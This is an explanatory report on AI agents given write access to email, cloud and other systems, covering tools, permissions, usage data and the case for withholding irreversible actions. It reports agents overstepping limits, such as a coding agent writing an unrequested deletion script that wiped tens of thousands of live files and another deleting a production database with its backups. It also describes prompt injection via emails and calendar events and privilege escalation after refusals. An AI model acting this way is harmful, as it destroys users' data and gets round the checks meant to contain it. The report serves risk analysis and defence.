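# AI agents with write access in email, hiring, drug discovery, cloud and telecoms

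## What write access means for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which takes several steps towards a goal with limited human involvement. The model itself only produces text. The tools are ordinary programs that search a mailbox, edit a file or restart a server. Read access lets an agent view data in a system without changing it, while write access lets it create, change, send or delete something there. Companies have begun to give agents write access in email, hiring, drug discovery laboratories, cloud computing and telecoms networks. Some people who work on these systems would keep agents from changing critical ones at all, while others think agents can make changes safely within limits. Much of the disagreement is about how an agent acts and whose permissions it uses.

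### The agent loop

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and says that every agent is built around the same loop. The software sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model then produces either a final message, which ends the loop, or a tool call, which is a request for an outside program to do one thing, such as read a file or send a message. After a tool call, the software runs the program, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Bolin also points out that the main output is often the changes the agent made on the machine rather than the final message.

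The model can act on a mailbox or server only by producing text, which a program with real permissions carries out. A check can come between these steps. Anthropic's documentation for its agent software, for example, describes rules that allow or block a tool call before it runs. The loop continues after a blocked call. The model receives the refusal as the call's result, and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not go on.

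Suppose someone asks an agent to tidy their inbox by filing newsletters, clearing out old notifications and drafting replies to anything urgent. Google offers a Gmail connector with a short list of tools for the agent to use. The agent might start by calling `search_threads`, which returns conversations with their senders, subjects and a snippet of each message. If a snippet isn't enough, it calls `get_thread` to read the full text. It also calls `list_labels` to see how the user files things. These calls only read the mailbox and leave it unchanged. The agent makes its first write when it calls `label_thread` on the newsletters, and it writes again when it calls `create_draft` for the urgent replies. Finally, it tells the user that the inbox is tidy.

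According to Google's *MCP Reference*, the connector's labelling tools accept Gmail's built-in labels, including TRASH and SPAM, so a call that looks like filing may throw a conversation away, even though no tool has "delete" in its name. A label on a thread also applies to messages that arrive in it afterwards, so one wrong call about an old conversation could send later replies to trash or spam too.

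An agent can also lose instructions during a long job. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the conversation approaches that limit, the software replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, which could include a user's request to "ask me before you bin anything". Anthropic advises keeping lasting rules in a file that the software sends with every request.

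### How tools reach an agent

Google's connector follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside software and data, which Anthropic released in November 2024. A company that wants agents to use its product writes a small program, called an MCP server, that lists the available tools. Any agent software that supports the standard can then call those tools. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* likens MCP to a universal plug. By July 2026, the main MCP software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the protocol's maintainers (2026), and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported over 950 servers in the company's own directory. Google opened its Workspace server to developers as a public preview on 1 May 2026.

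The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how AI agents connect to tools and leaves most safety decisions to the developers who build on it. Its specification allows a model to discover and call tools itself. A human "SHOULD" always be able to refuse a call, but the specification doesn't prescribe how the software should ask. Server developers can label a tool as read-only or destructive, and agent software should treat an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive. These labels are hints and don't restrict what a tool does, so a server can label a tool read-only "and delete your files anyway" (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026).

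A safeguard in the agent's own software may not cover tools that come from elsewhere. Codex runs its built-in command tool in a sandbox, which restricts the files and networks a program can reach. Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers run outside that sandbox and have to supply their own protection. The July 2026 version of MCP makes it easier for a tool to pause mid-call and ask the user to confirm, and the database company Supabase intends to use this before running a query that would delete data.

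### Whose rights the agent uses

A mail system or database allows or refuses an action based on a credential, which is a password, key or token that gives its holder certain rights there. An agent's rights therefore depend on whose credential it holds.

An agent often uses the credentials of the person who started it. The Gmail connector gives an agent the same permissions as the user. MCP servers on a personal computer also run "with your user account permissions", according to documentation quoted in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). In a company, an administrator can approve a connector once, and staff inherit access through their existing groups. With its user's permissions, an agent assigned to sort newsletters may also be able to open that user's contracts and salary letters. NIST, the US standards institute, discusses people sharing their credentials with agents as a new case of the old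 problem of password sharing, which security staff have long told users to avoid.

The alternative is to give the agent its own account. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) take up this idea in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, their premise is that a company's identity system should list agents as identifiable entities, whereas today they may run anonymously under shared credentials. With a separate account, an administrator can give the agent less access than its owner has, see in the logs whether the agent or the owner made a change, and shut the agent out without locking out the owner.

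An agent can also gain rights that nobody meant to give it. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes an agent that cannot delete a backup directly but may still be able to retrieve an administrator's token left in storage, take on a backup administrator's role, or get a helper service with wider rights to do the deletion. None of these routes would appear in a list of the agent's official tools. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and five partner agencies include this problem, known as privilege escalation, among the risks of agents. It can happen without an attacker or bad intent, since an agent that looks for another approach after a refusal could find a credential that works.

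### From reading to acting alone

An agent's access can range from read-only, the most cautious arrangement, to full freedom to act without approval. The next step up from read-only is letting the agent draft or propose actions. For example, `create_draft` saves a reply in the drafts folder. Strictly speaking, this is already write access because it adds a new object to the mailbox, but the reply stays there until a person decides to send it.

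Further along, the agent needs a person's approval before an action takes effect. *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) describes a laboratory agent like this, with more than 40 tools for running experiments and devices. Its read-only tools run automatically, while any operation that changes something waits for the user's explicit consent. At the far end, the agent acts without approval, and people find out what it did only if they check afterwards.

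An agent's place on this scale depends largely on its settings. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) distinguishes an agent's tools, which define what it can do, from its configuration, which determines how much of that it does without asking. Anthropic's software lets the same agent ask before using tools, edit files without asking, or bypass permission prompts. It recommends the last mode only for isolated environments. Users can also mix the levels, for example by allowing searches without approval but requiring approval for deletions.

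People differ in how they want write access controlled. The Model Context Protocol's blog reports that developers of autonomous agents see confirmation prompts as friction and would rather rely on sandboxes, while large companies want more detailed labels on tools. About 17% of users turn on the read-only mode that the code-hosting site GitHub provides.

### How much "write access" can cover

The term "write access" covers a wide range of permissions. Google divides access to a Gmail account into more than a dozen, and those that allow changes range from minor edits to full control of the account. The last column gives an example of what one mistake could do.

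| Gmail permission | What the holder can do | A possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| `gmail.labels` | See and edit labels | The user's filing system is gone |
| `gmail.send` | Send email as the user | A message goes to the wrong person |
| `gmail.compose` | Manage drafts and send email | An unfinished draft goes out |
| `gmail.settings.basic` | Change settings and filters | A bad filter misfiles new mail for months |
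| `gmail.modify` | Read, compose and send, but not delete permanently at once | Important mail sits in the trash |
| Full mailbox access | All of the above kinds of mail handling, plus immediate permanent deletion | Mail disappears without passing through the trash |

The permission behind a tool can also allow more than the tool does. Google's instructions for the Gmail connector include the `gmail.compose` permission, which covers sending, although the connector lists no tool that sends mail. Only the lack of such a tool stops the agent from sending mail, so a different program with the same token could send it.

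Outside email, write access covers an even wider range of actions. Stein sorts tools into those for perception, reasoning and action, and distinguishes narrow tools, such as one that only transfers a particular cryptocurrency, from general-purpose ones that control a web browser or run any code. Over the 16 months to February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use, mostly because of general-purpose tools. An agent that can operate a browser can do roughly whatever its logged-in user can do, without anyone granting each permission separately.

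### Undoing an action, and containing it

An action is reversible if someone can fully undo its effects. Sending an email, for example, is irreversible once the recipient has read it. Rollback means returning a system to a saved earlier state, for example by reloading yesterday's network settings after a bad change.

Many actions can be reversed only for a limited time, or only by certain people. Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages* states that a deleted message stays in the trash for 30 days, during which the user can recover it. Google's *Method* page for the permanent deletion command warns, "This operation cannot be undone." In a company account, however, an administrator has 25 days to restore permanently deleted messages, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. The administrator cannot restore deleted drafts or label organisation, so if an agent wrecks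 a user's labels while tidying, the messages may come back without their original organisation. Recovery also depends on somebody noticing the mistake before the deadline.

Which copy of a system the agent works on also matters. A production system is the live one that customers or staff depend on, such as the database that records a shop's orders. Staging is a test copy, where an engineer can let an agent try a database update and lose only test data if it fails.

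Blast radius is everything that one mistake or compromise can affect before a new authorisation is required. As an example, Jarmak cites a practitioner's report from spring 2026 of an agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds. The backups were unrecoverable too, because the same credentials gave access to both. The practitioner is the only source for this account, but any company can easily check whether its own credentials have the same fault. Jarmak adds that a warning in the agent's prompt does not shrink the blast radius, because the agent can still reach everything it could before.

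The usual rule for limiting that reach is least privilege, under which a person or program gets only the permissions its task needs. An agent that files newsletters would get permission to label mail but not to send it.

Prompt injection is text placed in an email, document or web page that the agent mistakes for an instruction, such as a line in a newsletter telling "the assistant" to forward the latest invoice to a stranger. It works because a language model receives both its user's instructions and the contents of the mailbox as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. Google warns users of its Gmail connector that hidden instructions in a message can let an attacker modify, steal or delete their data. Stein observes that an attacker can do harm this way only if the agent encounters the malicious text and has a tool to act on it.

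### Why read-only does not mean harmless

An agent without write access cannot change a system, but Jarmak points out that it may still disclose anything it can read. This can happen by accident, as when an agent summarises a personnel file for a colleague who had no right to see it.

An attacker can also use an agent to steal data. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker who controls a piece of the untrusted content can get the agent to read private data and send it out. The Model Context Protocol's blog recounts how researchers demonstrated this by putting malicious instructions in the description of a calendar event. The agent had both a calendar connector and a tool for running code.

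For that reason, the risk of an email search tool depends on what other tools the agent has. An inbox already supplies two parts of the combination, since it holds private correspondence and accepts messages from anyone. Even a tool that only fetches web pages can supply the third, because the address it requests can carry private text to whoever runs the site, and that disclosure can't be undone.

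## How much AI agents now change, and where

Nobody has a full count of the changes AI agents make. The companies that supply the models, the tools and the systems each hold part of the record, and few publish theirs. Researchers count what they can see, such as the tools developers publish, how often people install them, or the calls agents make through one company's service. These counts all show that agents already make many changes and that most of their work is in software. The counts contain much less about personnel records, laboratories and telecoms networks.

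### Tools that let agents act

The clearest sign of a shift from reading to acting comes from Stein, who collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers, covering November 2024 to February 2026. A language model sorted the tools into those that perceive, reason or act, and human checkers agreed with it 81% of the time. Stein estimated use from downloads on NPM and PyPI, two public libraries from which developers install software. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of these downloads. Among servers published by registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Total downloads grew from about 80,000 a month in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026.

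A download shows only that someone installed a server, not whether an agent ever called its tools. Stein counts each install as one use of every tool the server offers, so someone who installs a browser server just to read web pages also adds to the total for clicking and typing. The download figures cover only 3,854 of the servers, and 13 of those account for 79% of all NPM downloads, so mislabeling a few popular servers could shift the result. The figures also leave out connectors that run remotely or come built into a chatbot. Stein cautions that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out, rather than which companies rely on every day.

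The trend towards action tools is probably too large for these problems alone to explain. But the 65% figure is not the share of agents' actions that change something.

### Counting calls instead

Atlassian, which makes the task-tracking software Jira, reports that nearly a third of calls to its MCP server, which connects AI agents to its products, are writes, such as creating a task or updating its status. The server handles more than five million calls each working day, so agents make roughly 1.5 million changes a day in Atlassian's products. About 44% of the server's users are not on software teams. The figures come from a promotional post in which Atlassian doesn't explain how it classified the calls or report how many of the changes people later had to correct.

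*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large set of logs, covers 635,886 coding agent sessions on GitHub's cloud agent platform from May 2025 to 29 September 2026. GitHub displays these logs on public projects, so the researchers could include sessions that failed. The agents made 28.5 million tool calls, an average of 45.6 per session. File operations made up 39.9% of calls, and shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) made up 37.4%. Neither category separates reading from writing, since opening a file and editing it are both file operations, and a shell command can list a folder or delete it.

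Each of these agents works in a temporary copy of the project, then submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can accept or reject. Many of the edits in the logs therefore never changed a system that anyone depended on.

Use of the GitHub platform peaked at about 3,000 sessions a day in early April 2026 and fell to about 840 by September. Nearly all the sessions ran one product, GitHub's Copilot agent, so the fall may reflect developers switching to other agents rather than giving up on them. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that weekly users of OpenAI's Codex grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. In one week that June, 60.3% of the turns in Codex called at least one outside tool, compared with 21.9% in ChatGPT. Their data come from OpenAI and don't distinguish tool calls that read data from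 those that write it.

### How risky the calls are

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also estimates how risky agents' actions are. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build software on its Claude models. Claude read each call and the surrounding conversation, and scored the call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores in each group.

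About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a required approval. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible; Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer.

Some groups of calls involved work where mistakes can have serious consequences. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory scored 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy, which suggests that the agent was following fairly explicit instructions. Deploying fixes to live web applications scored 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy. Monitoring email and alerting staff to urgent messages scored 1.7 for risk and 7.5 for autonomy. Anthropic cannot tell whether any of these actions really took place, and believes many of the riskiest calls were security tests.

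The 0.8% figure is only partly reassuring. It amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample alone, and the share of jobs that include an irreversible action can be far higher than the share of calls. If 0.8% of calls were irreversible and were spread randomly across sessions as long as those on GitHub, about three in ten sessions would include at least one. In practice, such calls are probably concentrated in certain jobs, like answering customers, and rarer in coding. Anthropic couldn't calculate the rate per job because it has no reliable way to link separate calls into sessions.

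Sampling by call also gives more weight to long tasks. An agent that edits files 200 times counts 200 times as much as one that sends a single job offer. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes software work look like a larger part of agent use than it is. It could also make irreversible actions look rarer, if they tend to come from agents that take only a few consequential actions.

A single call may also look harmless when the sequence is not, as when an agent reads a customer list and then leaks it by fetching a web page. The mix of calls also changes during a job, and a random sample of calls combines the different stages. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) tracked agents through benchmark tasks and found that, in several setups, reading and searching made up 60% to 80% of calls in the first quarter of a job and almost none in the last quarter, when the agents mostly ran commands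 and wrote files.

The findings also depend on Claude's judgments. Claude had to infer from the text of a conversation whether an action could be undone, which often depends on something outside the conversation, such as whether the customer keeps backups. It could see that an agent seemed to have a safeguard, but not whether the safeguard worked. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, though a customer's staff may also review work later, where Anthropic can't see it. For privacy reasons, the company could not read the underlying data to check. All the calls came from Anthropic's customers, who may use agents differently from OpenAI's or Google's customers.

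### Why the figures differ

Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies comes from what they count.

| Source | What it counts | Share that acts or writes | Share for software work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein | Published tools | 36% | 67% |
| Stein | Downloads | 65% | 90% |
| Anthropic | Calls through its API | Not reported | About half |
| Atlassian | Calls to its own products | Nearly a third | Not reported |

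The first two rows describe the same collection of tools. Developers have published more tools for reading than for acting, but people install the servers with action tools far more often. Atlassian's lower figure is consistent with this because an agent asked to update one task may read several others first. Most of its calls can therefore be reads even when every job ends in a write.

The share of AI use that goes to computing work also depends on a platform's audience. In figures that Stein gathered from other studies, computing work made up 58% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models, but only 30% of requests to Comet, a browser agent from the search company Perplexity. NPM and PyPI serve programmers almost exclusively, so it's unsurprising that their downloads lean towards programming.

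### Beyond software

Outside software, the shares in the public data are small. In Anthropic's sample, business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few percent of calls. In Stein's data, scientific research made up 3% of downloads, and human resources and education, which Stein grouped together, made up less than 1%.

Finance stands out among high-stakes occupations, with more action tools than Stein's overall pattern would predict. The number of public servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein's blog summary, which stops in January 2026, gives a rise from 46 to over 1,200. Many of these servers deal in cryptocurrency, where transfers may be irreversible. In other high-stakes occupations, the tools tend to handle the less dangerous parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, process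 images but don't authorise prescriptions.

Stein measured stakes with a US government survey in which workers report how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. Most action tools belong to medium-stakes occupations such as systems administration. The rating applies to the whole occupation, so a tool for restarting a test server gets the same score as one that can delete a production database. This makes the rating of little use to a company deciding what an agent may do in its cloud account.

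*Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, looks at the same question using 696,291 tools on 123,069 servers, gathered from seven public directories in May 2026. That is about four times as many tools as Stein counted three months earlier, but Stein searched fewer places and discarded most of the servers found there, so the difference doesn't measure growth. Cohere matched each tool to the nearest task in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and asked a language model whether the tool could carry out that task. The model judged that only 2.6% of the tools could do so from start to finish. No tools matched tasks in 419 of the 923 occupations.

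The 2.6% figure means that few public tools replace a recognised piece of work by themselves. It doesn't measure how many tools can change things, because Cohere's test excludes any tool that handles just one step of a task, and a tool can do a lot of damage in one step. A tool can delete a candidate's record, for example, without performing a recruiter's job. Tools do reach some specialised jobs close to drug research, with 143 matching the work of clinical data managers and 82 that of biostatisticians. Cohere suggests that expert work is easier to automate when people already do it in software.

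Use can also spread quickly once a company encourages it. Johnston and colleagues report that OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff got almost none of their AI output from Codex in January 2026, and about three quarters by around early May. OpenAI is not a typical employer, since it builds the product, trains its staff to use it and doesn't limit their use. Among OpenAI's outside business customers, Codex produced 1.9% of the average legal user's output. A recruiter's output may also be a document for a colleague rather than a change to a candidate's record.

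### What companies sell

Businesses can now buy general-purpose agents that make changes without anyone starting them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used products available at the end of 2025. It included only products that had write access to a computer and could choose their own tools, so it can't show what proportion of all AI products have such access. Eight of the 13 listed products for automating business processes work by updating customer records.

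The index rates autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only watches. Chat assistants usually operate at levels 1 to 3, stopping after each set of actions until the user sends another message. Browser agents reach levels 4 and 5. An employee sets up a business agent step by step, at level 1 or 2, but once deployed it often runs at levels 3 to 5, and a new email or database change can trigger it with no person involved.

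Buyers have little published evidence on how safely these products behave. Only four of the 30 products in the index had a safety report on the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For 25 products, the researchers found no results from the developer's own safety tests. They relied on public documents and correspondence with the companies and didn't test the products, so a company may have run tests that it never published. The index also leaves out products built for one field and systems that companies build for their own use, including many of the agents that would work in a laboratory or a telecoms network.

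### Inside private systems

None of this research fully covers the agents companies build for their own use. A company that connects an agent to its own applicant database or network controls has little reason to publish the tool, so neither Stein nor Cohere would find it. Cohere thinks these private tools probably lean towards back-office work, so it treats its 2.6% as a minimum. If the company's agent runs on Claude, Anthropic may process its calls but would not learn whether a change took effect, what it cost or whether someone had to reverse it.

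As a result, nobody outside these companies knows how many agents can alter a payroll or a mobile network, or how often they get it wrong. Surveys give a rough idea of how many companies are interested. In a mid-2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, cited by Staufer and colleagues, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents, which could mean anything from a week's trial to an agent running in production. Stein, whose work is part of a collaboration with the Bank of England, suggests that regulators could learn more by interviewing and surveying the companies they oversee, though this takes a lot of work and they may learn of a new use months or a year late.

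## The case for keeping agents from changing critical systems

Some people would let AI agents read and analyse critical systems and propose changes, but have a person or a tested, fixed program make the changes. They argue that a mistake does more harm when the agent can act on it, and that for some actions no later check can help. This argument doesn't depend on agents making many mistakes.

The best-known statement of a closely related position is *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face. They sort AI systems into five levels by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three levels, the model picks between paths a programmer wrote, then picks tools and their inputs, then decides which steps to take and when to stop.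 At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. After reviewing agent products and research, they conclude that the risks to people grow as users hand over control. They oppose building "fully autonomous" agents, which can write and run their own code beyond predefined limits, and prefer systems that keep some human control. The title of *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) states a similar position.

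This is narrower than a ban on write access. An agent whose only tool deletes email isn't fully autonomous by that definition, but it can still empty a mailbox. Mitchell and colleagues also accept that more autonomous agents can be more useful.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) would either deny an agent permission to take any irreversible action that could cost a company more than it is willing to lose, or send the action through a separate, non-agentic route with its own authorisation. They argue that better monitoring can't replace this. Nagaraj and Lee work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, but write in their own names.

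### How an error grows

Nagaraj and Lee adapt a formula that banks use for bad loans. The expected harm from an agent is roughly the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times its blast radius. Severity depends on how much of the harm people can reverse, which requires them to notice it in time and then repair the damage. If people notice 80% of errors in time and can repair 90% of those, 28% of the harm remains. Giving an agent write access can make all of these factors worse.

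One reason is that an agent's output takes effect without anyone checking it first. A loan officer can question a credit model's number before lending any money, but when an agent makes a payment or edits a record, its output is the action. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites a finding of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents fail.

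An incident from September 2026 shows several other ways an error can grow. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported a developer's claim, made in a Reddit post that has since disappeared, that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had deleted 48,218 live project files in 103 seconds. The developer wanted the agent to repair software for analysing stock-options data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the agent was told to work on copies and leave the original files alone, and ten of the eleven repair jobs went well.

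The agent's last job was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing fixes. Antipov (2026) reports in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that an existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk. These led to the live project, and the new script followed them and deleted the files there.

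The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which only 7,332 were files in the old mirror. The script also damaged the local Git history, the record of earlier versions that the developer might have used to restore the project. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The developer admitted there was no current copy in a remote repository. The whole account comes from the developer, and Antipov found no independent confirmation of the loss.

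If the account is right, the script deleted about 468 live files a second, too fast for anyone to notice before the damage was done. At a steady pace, each minute's delay in stopping it would have meant about 28,000 more files deleted. The agent warned the developer that it had broken something, but only after the script had finished. An agent can also do all the damage in one step. A single call deleted a production database and its backups in nine seconds, according to lifeof_jer in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

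The agent also had far more access than its task required. The developer's instruction to leave the live files alone did not stop the script from reaching them. Claude Code has a sandbox, but Antipov notes that the built-in version doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows. When an agent has all its user's rights, even a trivial request can put at risk everything the user can change. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the professor also lost a year of lecture notes.

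When Claude Code met an obstacle, it wrote a new deletion script that nobody had asked for to finish the job. That persistence is much of what makes agents useful, but it means that a user who approves a goal may not foresee the steps an agent will take. An agent may also make things worse while trying to correct its own mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it to undo an error.

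Wrong data is harder to notice than missing files. If an agent enters the wrong address in a customer's record, the entry looks like any other, and the next employee or agent to open the record will probably trust it. Reid and colleagues observe that early errors in a long plan compound over every later step, and Nagaraj and Lee point out that agents increasingly use one another's output as input. The longer a wrong entry goes unnoticed, the more correct changes people make after it, and a rollback would erase those changes too.

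An attacker who steers an agent through prompt injection may be able to steal data even if the agent has no write access. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the attacker could then use the data to harm the user's finances or find more victims. If the agent has write access, the attacker can also change records, send messages or delete the evidence.

Nagaraj and Lee argue that an attack worsens all three factors in their formula at once, because the attacker induces harmful actions, suppresses detection and widens the agent's reach. Multiplying the factors' average values therefore understates the expected loss. In their simulation, that method gives $838 a session, while the true average is $1,775. Attacks occur in 3% of sessions but make up 98% of the costliest 1% of sessions. Nagaraj and Lee chose the inputs, including a rise in the chance of a harmful financial action from 0.4% to 18% per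 step during an attack. The simulation therefore shows why averages can mislead, but doesn't measure how much a company stands to lose.

### Rare errors at high volume

Even a reliable agent will make some irreversible mistakes if it acts often enough. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day. If 0.8% of the calls are irreversible, the rate Anthropic estimated for its own sample, the agents take 80 irreversible actions a day, or 29,200 a year. If one in 1,000 of those is wrong, the agents make about 29 irreversible mistakes a year.

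The one-in-1,000 error rate is an assumption. At one in 10,000, there would be about three mistakes a year, and at one in 100 there would be 292. Irreversible actions may also go wrong less often if companies take more care with them, or more often if attackers target them. The total also doesn't measure harm, since one deleted customer database could close the company, while 29 emails to the wrong colleague might cause some embarrassment. Employees who took the same 29,200 actions with the same error rate would also make 29 mistakes, so the calculation alone is no reason to prefer people.

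A low error rate per action can give false comfort because the chance of at least one harmful action grows with the number of actions. Nagaraj and Lee calculate this chance over T steps as 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the chance of harm at each step. With the figures above, h is eight in a million per call, and the chance of at least one wrong irreversible action is about 8% in a day and 91% in 30 days.

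When h is small, doubling the number of steps slightly less than doubles this chance under Nagaraj and Lee's formula. If h is 1%, for example, the chance is 9.6% after ten steps and 18.2% after twenty. This contradicts their statement that the chance rises "super-linearly", or more than twofold, though longer runs without a check are still riskier.

### One fault in many copies

A thousand agents running the same model may all misread an instruction in the same way, whereas a thousand employees tend to make different mistakes on different days. Nagaraj and Lee prove that, under certain assumptions, adding more agents doesn't average out the losses from a shared fault.

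One risk model divides each agent's loss into two parts. The first part comes from the agent's own faults, which are independent of other agents' faults and cause an average loss of μ. The second comes from a shared fault, such as a bad model update, which occurs with probability p and then causes an average loss of M per agent. The model measures risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%.

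As the number of agents grows, good and bad luck with independent faults offset one another, and the average loss per agent from these faults settles at μ. The shared fault doesn't average out in this way, because in any period it hits either all the agents or none. The average loss per agent is therefore about μ in most periods and μ + M when the shared fault occurs. If p is no more than 1%, all the periods with a shared fault fall within the worst 1% of periods. The average loss is μ + Mp/0.01 in that worst 1% and μ + Mp over all periods, and neither formula depends on the number of agents.

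Suppose the shared fault has a 0.5% chance of occurring in each period and costs $1,000 per agent, and the agents' own faults cost $2 on average. The table gives the results for a very large number of agents. In the last two rows, the agents are divided equally among models that fail independently.

| Arrangement | Average loss per agent | Average loss per agent in the worst 1% of periods |
|---|---|---|
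| Every agent fails independently | $7 | $7 |
| All agents share one model | $7 | $502 |
| Agents divided between two models | $7 | $502 |
| Agents divided among ten models | $7 | $113 |

Using two models halves the size of each shared fault but nearly doubles the chance of one, so the loss in the worst 1% of periods doesn't change. With ten models, that loss falls by more than three quarters.

The mathematics is standard, and Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this by comparing it to existing models of loan portfolios. It is harder to know how often agents share a fault. The same model may behave differently with other instructions, tools and data, and a fault that affects only one agent in twenty would cost the group an average of $50 per agent rather than $1,000. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, which covers losses that people could recover, sharing a model removes only part of the benefit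 of spreading the risk. A single agent needs a reserve of $2,245, while 256 agents on a shared model need $782 each, compared with $153 each if they fail independently.

The result also supports using several models more directly than it supports denying agents write access, and Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting dependence on any one model. But using different models may not be enough if agents react to each other. If each agent's harm includes half the average harm of its peers, the average loss doubles. Nagaraj and Lee also prove that agents with entirely different models can fail together if they defer to one another more under stress. A company that wants agents to perform the same critical operation at hundreds of sites can avoid having to estimate these effects by withholding permission.

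### Losses that later review cannot reduce

Nagaraj and Lee also argue that no amount of later review can make up for giving an agent the power to cause irreversible harm. Their proof separates recoverable losses from catastrophic ones, which come from irreversible actions that each cause at least a fixed loss. A company can defend itself in three ways: reviewing the agent's actions, making them easier to reverse, or preventing them by making them impossible for the agent. The proof depends on the assumption that only prevention affects catastrophic losses.

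With unlimited capacity for review and recovery but no prevention, the company can reduce its recoverable losses to zero but leaves the catastrophic ones unchanged, so its expected shortfall can't fall below the level those losses produce on their own. If a catastrophic action is rarer than the 1% of sessions under examination, that level is at least the action's minimum cost times its probability, divided by 1%. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, the action costs at least $50,000 and has about a 0.6% chance of occurring in a session, which gives roughly $29,700. The company therefore can't meet its $2,500 limit without prevention. The cheapest solution they find prevents about 99% of these actions, even though prevention is the most expensive of the three defences per unit.

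The argument also extends to many agents that share a model. In that version, a company can reduce the irreversible losses from a shared fault as much by halving the share of agents exposed to it as by preventing half of the extra failures.

The proof is valid, but it assumes that review can't affect a loss, which is nearly the same as its conclusion that more review won't reduce the loss. Whether the assumption is true depends on when the review takes place. A manager can stop an email that needs approval before it goes out, but can't take it back once it has been sent.

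Nagaraj and Lee concede this point, saying that if review blocks a catastrophic action with probability q, only a fraction 1 − q of the minimum loss remains. In one of their simulations, reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they examine, including catastrophic ones, which contradicts the assumption behind the proof. In their example, simulated catastrophic losses are about $148,000 in the worst 1% of sessions, and review would have to block more than 98% of catastrophic actions to bring that below $2,500. That standard is demanding, but the proof doesn't show that review can't meet it.

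Later review can also prevent further mistakes, even if it can't undo those already made. A company that investigates the first of its 29 wrong actions may find a cause that would have produced several of the others. Review helps much less when one call does all the damage or a shared fault affects every agent at once.

The better argument for prevention is that any failure rate above zero adds up if the agent acts often enough. In the simulation where review can block catastrophic actions, even the most thorough review misses one in about 0.066% of sessions. The rate is invented, but at that rate a company with a million sessions a year would have about 660 catastrophes. A company that can't survive even one has good reason to remove the agent's permission to take such actions altogether.

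This reasoning applies only to irreversible actions that do serious harm. Nagaraj and Lee say that review, rollback and limits on how far damage can spread work well against reversible harm that isn't shared across agents. Their results therefore support denying an agent the power to destroy backups or make irrevocable payments, but not banning every edit to a production system.

### Whether ordinary scripts are any different

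One objection is that most of this is true of any automation. Ordinary scripts also act without a person approving each step, work faster than anyone can follow, run with their owner's access rights and repeat the same mistake on every machine. A person could easily have written a cleanup script that followed the same 614 links, and companies let scripts change critical systems every day.

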